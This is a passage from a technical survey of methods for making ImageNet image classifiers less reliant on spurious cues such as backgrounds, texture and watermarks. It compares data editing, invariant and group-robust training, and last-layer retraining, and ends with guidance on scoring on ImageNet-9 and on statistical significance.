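| ImageNet-mini | 73.1% | 17.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-mini and CGN images | 11.4% | 18.2% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 1.7 |

The baseline's figures seem inconsistent. A network that picks the right one of 1,000 classes for 73% of photographs should pick the right one of nine broad groups even more often, but the baseline did so only 17% of the time. Ankit and colleagues blame the small training set, but an error in converting the 1,000 classes to the nine groups seems more likely. The gaps are small because both classifiers get most images wrong. Their shape head had no more shape bias than the baseline (47.0% against 48.1%), although the baseline's figure is more than twice the usual one for ResNet-50.

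With the default settings, both teams estimated that training a CGN for ImageNet on one graphics card would take about a week or more, rather than the claimed 12 hours. Bagad and colleagues reduced this to about 20 hours after finding another settings file in the published code.

### Editing the training photographs

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, edit real photographs instead of generating whole pictures. They make two kinds of edit:

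- They remove the object and fill the hole. If the original showed a bird, the training label for the new image is "not bird".
- They keep the object and change the background. The label stays the same.

They call the first kind "counterfactual" and the second "factual", although both are counterfactual in the sense that one factor changes and the others stay the same.

Images without an object need their own penalty because the classes don't include "not bird". This penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the original class. If the network still gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for a forest without a bird, the penalty is −log(0.1), or about 2.3. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes, but this did little to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

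Their test on ImageNet images uses ImageNet-9. They trained a variant of ResNet-50 on its roughly 45,000 training photographs, three times for each method. The table shows the average accuracy and the BG-gap calculated from it. For "inpainting", a generative network filled the hole. For "tiling", copies of a strip of background filled it. For "shuffled", the background's pixels were in random order.

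| Edited images added to training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 71.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% | 19.5 |
| Object removed, inpainting | 80.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 15.4 |
| Object removed, tiling | 81.9% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 45.9% | 12.3 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5% | 73.8% | 57.1% | 53.3% | 16.7 |
| Object removed (inpainting) and background shuffled | 81.2% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 54.2% | 13.3 |

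Using both edits narrows the gap by 6.2 points, entirely because accuracy on random backgrounds improves. Accuracy rises by 6.7 points on Mixed-Rand and 0.5 on Mixed-Same, but falls by 0.8 points on the original photographs. This is a more useful way to narrow the gap than the CGN's, but it starts from a much weaker classifier. Even 58.2% on Mixed-Rand is 20 points below the accuracy Sauer and Geiger measured for an ordinary network trained on all of ImageNet.

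Chang and colleagues found that training on edited images helped less when they added more unedited photographs to the training set. They could edit only the photographs with bounding boxes, so the edited images became a smaller share of the training set. They didn't test whether the method would improve a classifier trained on all of ImageNet.

The network trained with tiled images has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest accuracy on all three composite sets, probably because Xiao and colleagues built those sets with tiled backgrounds. A bird in Mixed-Same stands in front of a tiled scene from another bird photograph, and the network had been trained to classify tiled bird scenes as "not bird". This would lower accuracy most on Mixed-Same, where it falls by 12 points, and hardly affect the original photographs, where it stays the same. Chang and colleagues did avoid a similar overlap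 that would have given their method an unfair advantage. They didn't train on randomly swapped backgrounds for this test, because such images are made in the same way as Mixed-Rand.

#### Better recognition or less use of background

Shuffling the background raises accuracy on all four sets, including those where the background helps. This suggests that the network didn't only learn to ignore backgrounds but also got better at recognising objects, perhaps because it saw each one more often.

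To separate the two effects, Chang and colleagues compared Mixed-Next with the original photographs, which show the same objects. They measured how much the probability of the new background's class rises when that background replaces the original. It rises by 10.1 points for the ordinary network, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds, and 7.4 after training with objects removed by inpainting. Removing objects therefore weakens the background's influence more than shuffling does, even though shuffling improves accuracy more.

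They also checked how well heat maps of the pixels that influence each network overlap with the objects. One network, trained with a strong penalty for depending on background pixels, had almost the same overlap on Mixed-Next as the network trained with shuffled backgrounds, but its accuracy there was 45.9%, compared with 53.3% for the other network. Classifiers therefore need to be tested on changed backgrounds even when their heat maps are centred on the object.

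#### Results outside ImageNet

Chang and colleagues' other two tests don't use ImageNet images. One of them, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the background matching their habitat. On test images with swapped backgrounds, the two edits together raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.6%, but accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

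The other set contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test uses cameras at new locations. With the best pair of edits, the score rose from 70.2 to 72.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but repeated runs varied by about as much as the gain. This is the only one of the three tests where the background shift occurs naturally, and the improvement was smallest here. The best way to fill the holes also differed between datasets. Tiling did badly on ImageNet-9 but was part of the best pair for the wildlife cameras.

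### Automated Background Swapping

Chang and colleagues need to know where the object is in every photograph they edit. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this requirement to a few hundred photographs. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. A person divides each of these photographs into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain part of the object. A small network, the detector, learns from them to find the object in the rest of the training set.
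2. An infilling model completes the background where the object was.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, after rotating, resizing and moving it.

The detector gives every square a probability of belonging to the object, and the method uses two cut-off values. The cut-out includes only squares that almost certainly belong to the object, so it contains little of the old scene. The program removes even doubtful squares from the background, because if part of a bird remains, the infilling model may fill in the rest of the bird.

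The main tests use Waterbirds, Spawrious (a set of generated dog pictures), and a new set of artificial vehicle pictures. None of them uses ImageNet images. Roder and Schweighofer report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of object and background the classifier handles worst. The hardest version of Waterbirds has no training images in which the background conflicts with the bird.

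| Method | Waterbirds, no conflicting training images | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| AutoBackSwap with exact outlines | Not reported | 90.1% |

Creating the combinations that a training set lacks evidently helps a great deal. The gap between the two editing methods is smaller. AutoBackSwap is far ahead on Waterbirds, level on vehicles, and ahead in four of six versions of the dog test, once by only 0.2 points. Roder and Schweighofer reran Chang and colleagues' method with the infilling model they used for AutoBackSwap, which makes the comparison fairer. But AutoBackSwap also rotates, resizes and moves the objects, which they say improves its results, so its lead on Waterbirds may not come from the swapped backgrounds alone.

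The quality of the infilling made little difference. On Waterbirds, filling the hole with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. The labels for the detector mattered more. Marking too many squares as object did little harm, but marking only those entirely inside the bird caused a sharp drop.

One annotator needed only a little over four hours to mark 287 Waterbirds photographs, but every object in that set is a bird, and every object in the other two sets is a dog or a vehicle. Spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 287 photographs would leave most classes with no example. It is unknown whether a detector trained on so few could find maypoles, snorkels and neck braces, or whether AutoBackSwap would avoid the drop in accuracy on unaltered photographs that Xiao and colleagues saw after training on composites. ImageNet-9 would be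 a natural dataset for testing both.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses generated backgrounds instead of pasted scenes. An image generator draws four new backgrounds around each object, and a network then learns to represent all versions of the same object similarly. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when the same images were used as ordinary training data. But Deep Feature Reweighting, which only retrains the last layer, reached 92.3% in the same comparison without generated images. Yadav and colleagues didn't test their method on ImageNet-9 or any other ImageNet variant.

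### What the user has to know about the cue

None of these methods discovers on its own which features are spurious. Each needs different information about the object or the cue.

| Method | Test sets made from ImageNet photographs | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| CGN | ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-9 | A decision about which of shape, texture and background should count |
| Chang and colleagues | ImageNet-9 | The object's outline or box in every edited photograph |
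| AutoBackSwap | None | The object's rough position in a few hundred photographs |
| Yadav and colleagues | None | The object's name and the kind of background in every training photograph |

AutoBackSwap and the method of Chang and colleagues don't require anyone to know whether the cue is grass, snow or a watermark, as long as it lies outside the object. Yadav and colleagues' method requires knowing the kind of background. None of the three editing methods can remove a cue on the object itself, such as its texture, unless someone identifies the cue and designs an edit for it. The CGN can also vary texture, but it can't separate cues within the same part. For example, its texture generator controls colour and surface pattern together.

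Sauer and Geiger also show how a tester might find out which factor to trust. Using the digits with coloured backgrounds, they trained three classifiers on CGN images, one for each factor, and tested them on sets in which colour matched the class 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier scored 85% on all three sets. The classifier that used background colour rose from 82% to 90%, and the one that used the digit's colour rose from 59% to 65%. Shape is the factor to keep, because only its result was stable. Choosing by accuracy would have favoured background colour on two of the three sets. Like invariant risk minimization, the procedure needs several datasets in which the cue varies in strength, and ImageNet isn't divided that way.

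## Testing other ways of training classifiers to ignore a cue

A classifier can also learn to ignore a cue without edited images. Some methods compare photographs from several sources that differ in how strong the cue is, and others use photographs with labels for the cue. ImageNet has neither, so many tests at its scale start from an ordinary network and retrain only its last layer.

### Invariant risk minimization

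Along with their example of cows and camels, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses photographs from at least two environments, such as two countries, to look for features that a classifier can best use in the same way in all of them. Suppose the animals stand on their usual ground 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only the ground should then be 80% confident in the first country and 90% confident in the second, so no single rule is best in both. If the animal's outline indicates the right class 90% of the time everywhere, the same rule for using it is best in both countries, so the outline is the kind of feature IRM looks for.

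Checking directly whether a rule is the best possible in every environment would mean solving a separate training problem for each one at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is nonzero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, and zero otherwise.

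In the example, a classifier that uses only the ground and trains on equal numbers of photographs from both countries ends up 85% confident. That is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second, so the slopes are about +0.09 and −0.09 and the penalty is above zero. A classifier that uses the outline with 90% confidence has a slope of zero in both countries. A classifier whose output is always zero does too, which is why the formula also includes the ordinary loss.

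Giving one country more weight in training wouldn't have the same effect. In any mixture of the two countries' data, the ground matches the animal between 80% and 90% of the time, so a classifier still gains accuracy by using the ground. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that minimising the error in the worst environment amounts to ordinary training on some weighted mixture of the environments.

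IRM is hard to use on ImageNet because the photographs have class labels but no environment labels. Dividing them at random would produce groups with nearly the same mix of backgrounds, so the penalty would have almost no effect. Researchers could sort them by country or website instead, but IRM can only remove cues whose strength differs between the groups. IRM's main guarantee that the predictor stays invariant in new environments also doesn't extend to a nonlinear model such as a ResNet-50. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains, that guarantee covers linear models and sufficiently diverse training environments.

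In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested a related method, EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), on ImageNet. EIIL guesses the missing groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained ordinary network. It lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6% and widened the BG-gap from 5.2 to 6.4 points. The drop from ImageNet to Stylized-ImageNet shrank from 69.4 to 66.0 points, but only because ImageNet accuracy fell. Accuracy on the repainted images also fell, from 7.0% to 5.5%. Because the groups were guesses and the method retrained only the last layer, we can infer little from these results about how IRM would perform with real environments.

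### Group-robust training

Group-robust training divides the training photographs by both class and cue. Waterbirds, for example, has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, ranging from 56 to 3,498 training photographs. Some groups contain only exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, so a mixture of these groups, unlike a mixture of the two countries, can remove the correlation. If all four groups count equally, each type of bird appears on land half the time.

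A common version, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest loss. The usual score is worst-group accuracy. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.4% for Group DRO, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. Group DRO's average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, is lower than that of ordinary training (93.5% against 98.1%).

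Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, don't need group labels for the training photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all of them still use group-labelled validation photographs to choose their settings.

Worst-group accuracy is hard to use with 1,000 classes. With 14 background labels, as in CounterAnimal, ImageNet would have 14,000 groups, with fewer than four validation photographs in each on average. Even if a classifier were 75% accurate in every group and every group had four photographs, it would get all four wrong in about 55 groups by chance, so its measured worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

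### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is one of the debiasing methods that Fatima and colleagues tried on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. It is based on the idea that an ordinary network can already recognise the object but gives the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the second, although the background alone would have been enough to classify its training images.

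A ResNet-50 converts each image into 2,048 numbers, called *features*, and its last layer combines them into a score for each class. DFR keeps the features and fits a new last layer to images in which the cue no longer indicates the class. The fitting is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes only minutes once the features are computed, even on all of Stylized-ImageNet.

On Waterbirds, about 500 photographs were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method depends on good features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%.

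#### Backgrounds

For ImageNet-9, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted three kinds of last layer to the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using the original training photographs, Mixed-Rand training images, or both.

The baseline is the layer fitted to originals, which scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on Mixed-Rand. Xiao and colleagues and Sauer and Geiger reported Mixed-Rand scores 7 to 10 points lower for nominally the same network with its own 1,000-class layer. Fitting a nine-class layer to ordinary photographs may therefore raise accuracy without any attempt to make the classifier ignore the cue. Comparing DFR with the earlier published figures would count that gain as part of DFR's effect.

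Fitting the layer to Mixed-Rand images raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand well above the baseline. It also raised accuracy on objects against black and on objects pasted onto paintings. Including the original photographs in the training data preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary images. The main experiment doesn't include Mixed-Same, so it doesn't measure the BG-gap.

The improvement on Mixed-Rand is hard to interpret because the training and test images were made the same way. The new layer may give less weight to scenery, but it may also have adapted to pasted images, as the networks that Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned apparently did.

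The gain extends to new kinds of scenery, the black and painted backgrounds, but those images use the same sort of cut-outs. ImageNet-R has no pasted objects, and there the gain was small even with all 45,000 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues give the reasonable explanation that backgrounds are not the main change in ImageNet-R, but this means that none of these tests shows a clear benefit on unedited photographs with unusual backgrounds. A layer fitted to Mixed-Same would be a useful control for the pasting.

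#### Texture

The texture experiment separates training from testing better, because the training and test images were made with different style-transfer methods. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted only the last layer to Stylized-ImageNet, then measured shape bias on cue-conflict images made by Geirhos and colleagues. The table compares the results with those from training the whole network.

| Part trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
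|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer only | Stylized-ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Retraining the last layer on repainted images alone adds 12.6 points of shape bias but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 10.9 points. Retraining it on both sets is a better trade-off, adding 9.2 points of shape bias and lowering accuracy by 1.5 points. It also improves accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, nearly as much as training the whole network on both sets.

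Training the last layer alone can only reweight existing features, which probably explains why the shape bias stays far below 81.4%. It gains 0.9 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 5.9 for training the whole network. So for damaged images, most of the benefit of repainted training images seems to come from learning different features.

### ImageNet-W: a watermark that suggests "carton"

Background and texture are well-known cues, so designers of training methods know to target them. Li and colleagues found a less obvious cue in ImageNet's training photographs of cartons, many of which have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has such a watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation photographs.

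Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation photograph. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. Their two main scores are the accuracy lost over all 1,000 classes and the accuracy gained on the carton class.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Averaged over all the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. The cue also affects networks that weren't trained on ImageNet. Two CLIP models trained on LAION, which also contains watermarked cartons, gained 12 and 16 points on cartons. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

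A mark across the middle of a picture can obscure the object, so the overall loss doesn't come only from the mark's link with cartons. A CLIP model trained on OpenAI's images lost 4.4 points, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so nearly all of its loss must have another cause. Testing a mark of the same size and strength that isn't linked to any class would help separate the two effects. The gain on cartons is more specific to the cue, but ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so one photograph changes the score by 2 points.

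### Reducing one cue and relying on another

Li and colleagues argue that methods designed to reduce reliance on one cue often increase reliance on another. Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a set of composite images they built. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these two cues, the background and the object, matches the type of car in 95% of training images. The table shows how much accuracy falls when one or both cues are misleading, relative to images with the training set's mix of cues.

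| Training | Cue labelled in training | Points lost, background misleading | Points lost, object misleading | Points lost, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object beside the car | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling the background makes the classifier much better on misleading backgrounds but much worse on misleading objects. Labelling the objects does the reverse. Three other methods that use cue labels, including DFR, show the same pattern.

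*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simple linear model in which the object being classified and the cues each have a weighted vote. Suppose a car has 2 votes, the background 2, and the object beside the car 3. If only the object beside the car is misleading, the right answer wins by 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If training removes the background's votes, the right answer loses by 1, because those votes had helped offset the misleading object's 3. When both cues are misleading, the right answer loses by 3 before the change and by only 1 after it.

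In this model, removing a cue never makes the worst case worse, and the remaining cues never gain weight relative to the object. A larger loss on the second cue therefore doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it more. The UrbanCars results fit this model, since the loss when both cues are misleading shrinks in every row where Group DRO has labels for only one cue. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on artificial and real images. The accuracy figures alone can't rule out that those networks learn to give the second cue more weight. Either way, the classifier does worse on images where only the second cue is misleading.

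The theory also identifies a risk in training on edited images. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 otherwise perfect training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. The edit had changed the object but kept the old label. Limiting the size of the weights made the model more tolerant of such errors.

#### The trade on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 using images with one cue changed. The last row of the table shows their own method, which combines all three kinds of change.

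| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Points lost to the watermark | Points gained on cartons | Points lost on Stylized-ImageNet | Points lost on ImageNet-R | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Repainted | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
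| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Training on each kind of edited image reduces the effect of the cue that was edited. Li and colleagues count any increase in another column as greater reliance on that column's cue, but most of these increases are tiny. Training on the watermark images raises the BG-gap by 0.15 points, or about six of the 4,050 test images. The rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three photographs. The table is good evidence that reducing reliance on one cue doesn't remove reliance on the others, but weak evidence that it increases that reliance.

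Changing the pretraining method produced a larger trade-off between the two tests. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with only its last layer fitted to ImageNet, lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. But its BG-gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the gap to 4.4, so pretraining on those images doesn't necessarily produce a larger gap.

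#### Last Layer Ensemble

Last Layer Ensemble has four last layers that share one set of features. One trains on ordinary images, one on watermarked images, one on repainted images and one on images with changed backgrounds. A fifth layer learns to classify images into these four kinds, and its output determines how much weight each of the four layers gets.

When Li and colleagues replaced this recognition step with equal weights for the four layers, the loss to the watermark rose from 6.2 to 17.8 points. Training one layer on all four kinds of image kept that loss low, at 6.7 points, but gave a BG-gap of 5.1, almost the same as ordinary training. The full method also helped a stronger network, a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, reducing the loss to the watermark from 4.4 to 1.7 points and the BG-gap from 3.5 to 2.8, with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy.

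The method does best on tests that resemble its training. It was trained on watermarks, style transfer and replaced backgrounds, and three of the tests use the same kinds of change. It may work partly by detecting the marks that editing leaves and switching to the layer trained on them. A new cue, such as a price tag, would have no layer of its own. On ImageNet-R, whose pictures are less like the training images, the method's loss is only 1.3 points smaller than the ordinary network's, and training on repainted images alone does better.

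### Noise on the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared how much classifiers rely on the object and the background without replacing either. They added random noise to one region at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with a mask for each object. They kept each network's features and fitted a new last layer to these classes, and every network then reached at least 90% accuracy.

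If a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two, then

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means that noise on the object does relatively more harm. The denominator adjusts for how well the network withstands noise in general. A network with 80% accuracy when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy gets a score of 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. One with accuracies of 95% and 85% gets 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, although the gap between them is smaller.

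Adversarially trained ResNets, which learn to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels, scored lowest, well below ordinary ResNets. Networks trained by contrastive methods, such as CLIP, also tended to score lower than networks of the same family trained on labels. Vision transformers with 32-pixel patches scored lower than those with 16-pixel patches, which agrees with the COVAR results for small objects.

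A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the background has become more important. If training leaves accuracy with a noisy background at 80% but raises accuracy with a noisy object from 50% to 70%, the score falls from 0.43 to 0.20, although the network is no more sensitive to the background than before. Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, and adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, which makes a real dependence on background more likely. But noise and grey both remove information, whereas Mixed-Rand adds scenery that may suggest a wrong class.

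Heat maps of the regions that influenced each network overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, even though the networks differed greatly in sensitivity. As in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, changing the images revealed a difference that the maps did not show.

The background results suggest that adversarial training does not make networks rely less on spurious cues in general, even though Kim and colleagues measured a high shape bias for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Judging adversarial training by the shape-bias test alone could therefore be misleading.

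### Choosing cues the method was not told about

Before testing a method, a tester should list the cues that were already used to develop it. These include cues changed in its training images, cues that someone labelled, and cues in the validation images used to choose its settings. Good results on those cues show that the training achieved its immediate aim.

A stronger test of the same cue uses images made differently from the training images. A layer fitted to Mixed-Rand could be tested on real photographs sorted by background, and a network trained on repainted images on photographs with the texture smoothed.

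The tester should also include at least one cue that the method does not target. ImageNet-W is convenient for testing methods aimed at background or texture because it only adds a watermark to the ordinary validation photographs and needs no masks or generated images.

Changing two cues at once is also worthwhile. On UrbanCars, the ordinary network lost 15.3 points of accuracy when the background was misleading, 11.2 when the object beside the car was misleading, and 69.2 when both were. The car's own features usually outweighed either cue alone but not the two together. A similar test on ImageNet could add the watermark to both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand and compare the BG-gap with and without it.

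## Scoring, comparing and reporting results

An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 probabilities for each test image. A tester has to make several choices to turn these into a claim such as "this method halves the BG-gap", and some of those choices can change the result more than the training methods do. The steps below mostly use ImageNet-9 as the example, but they also apply to other altered test sets.

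### From 1,000 classes to nine

ImageNet-9 has nine broad groups that cover 370 of the 1,000 classes, so the tester needs a rule for converting one set of labels to the other. In this made-up example, a network sees a dog beside a lake:

| ImageNet class | Probability | Group in ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | 30% | None |
| Drake (a male duck) | 25% | Bird |
| Ten breeds of dog, 4% each | 40% | Dog |
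| Everything else | 5% | Various |

Three reasonable rules give three different answers:

- The top class of all 1,000 is "lakeside", which belongs to no group, so the answer is wrong.
- The top class of the 370 is "drake", so the answer is "bird", which is also wrong.
- The group with the highest total probability is "dog", with 40% against 25% for "bird", so the answer is right.

Summing the class probabilities within each group suits a test that doesn't require identifying the breed, and Li used it for the COCO composites. But it favours groups with many classes. If a network spreads its probability evenly over the 370 classes for every image, "dog" gets 116/370 = 31% and "fish" gets 16/370 = 4%, so the network always predicts "dog". Its accuracy on dogs is then 100%, but its overall accuracy is only 11% because the test has the same number of images from each group.

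Accuracy can't be lower when the network chooses from the 370 classes than when it chooses from all 1,000, because a right answer that ranks first among 1,000 also ranks first among 370. It can be higher, because the shorter list excludes answers such as "lakeside". As with the restricted list of labels in cue-conflict tests, the network gets credit for answers it wouldn't have given if it had chosen from all 1,000. Networks probably give more scenery answers when the background is misleading, so the choice of rule can change the BG-gap as well as the accuracy. A tester who saves the probabilities can apply all three rules with little extra work and see whether the conclusion depends on the rule.

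### Networks that have no class outputs

Many recent image networks don't output classes at all. They convert an image into a list of features for other programs to use. To test one on ImageNet-9, a tester can freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features. Each group k gets a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and its score for an image with features f is

s_k = w_k · f + b_k

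The group with the highest score is the answer. The tester fits the weights on the Original training photographs and uses them unchanged on the composites.

Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, used this procedure to compare three ways of training an image network on about 92 million captioned web images. All three networks had the same design (ViT-B/16) and saw the same number of training examples. They differ in how they learn from the captions:

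- InfoNCE, the method behind CLIP, trains the network to pick out an image's own caption from the other captions in the batch.
- SigLIP treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question.
- LeVLJEPA uses only matching pairs. It predicts the caption's features from the image's and the image's from the caption's, with a penalty that prevents the networks from giving every input the same features.

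| Training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.21 | 11.26 |

LeVLJEPA has the highest accuracy on all three sets and loses the least from Original to Mixed-Rand. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to the background. The BG-gap (the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand), which they don't report, doesn't support this, because it is 0.2 points smaller for SigLIP. LeVLJEPA loses less than SigLIP overall only because it loses less from Original to Mixed-Same, where the background still matches the class. It may therefore be more robust to pasting, or to unusual backgrounds from the right class.

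These gaps of 11 to 12 points aren't comparable with the 6- or 7-point gaps for a ResNet-50 that uses its own 1,000 outputs. The linear classifier was trained to separate nine groups on photographs whose backgrounds matched their objects, so background information could help it tell the groups apart, as it could for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on nine groups.

A background test might also rank networks differently depending on whether the tester uses a linear classifier or compares each image with written class names. On ImageNet, LeVLJEPA and SigLIP have similar accuracy with a linear classifier (65.4% and 66.3%), but with class names LeVLJEPA scores 42.5% and SigLIP 50.8%.

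### How large a difference can be due to chance

If a classifier is right on a share p of n images, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 80% on the 4,050 images of ImageNet-9 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,050), or 0.63 percentage points. If two classifiers with about this accuracy are tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.63 = 0.89 points. Their accuracies would have to differ by 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.7 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

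#### Pairing the answers

Testers normally give both classifiers the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Images that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If only classifier A is right on b images and only classifier B is right on c images, the difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For example, A alone might be right on 160 images and B alone on 120. A then leads by 40 images, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the lead is probably real, although with separate samples it would need to be 1.7 points.

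The same formula works for the BG-gap of a single classifier, because Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same objects. Sauer and Geiger reported that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 86.2% on Mixed-Same and 78.9% on Mixed-Rand. As an invented example consistent with those accuracies, the network might recognise 450 objects only in Mixed-Same and 154 only in Mixed-Rand. The gap of 7.3 points would then have a standard error of 0.60 points, compared with 0.84 if the two sets were treated as separate samples.

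Comparing the gaps of two classifiers involves four accuracies, so the sampling error is larger than for a single gap. With separate samples and accuracies like these, the gaps would have to differ by about 2.3 points to be distinguished from sampling error. If the same objects are used throughout, the tester can calculate each classifier's loss on each object between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, then subtract one classifier's loss from the other's. The standard error is calculated from the spread of these differences.

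A *bootstrap* serves the same purpose without a formula. A program draws objects at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. Each draw must keep all the answers for an object together. Li resampled source photographs because each object appears in eight composites. The 6,400 composites come from only 1,600 photographs, so treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

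Comparing many classifiers can also produce apparent leads by chance. The 14 classifiers that passed Li's compositing check on the new photographs form 91 pairs, and Li found a reliable lead in 79 of them. At Li's 5% limit for each direction, 91 pairs of equally good classifiers would produce about nine apparent leads on average. Chance could therefore account for a few of the 79 leads, but not most of them.

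#### Variation between training runs

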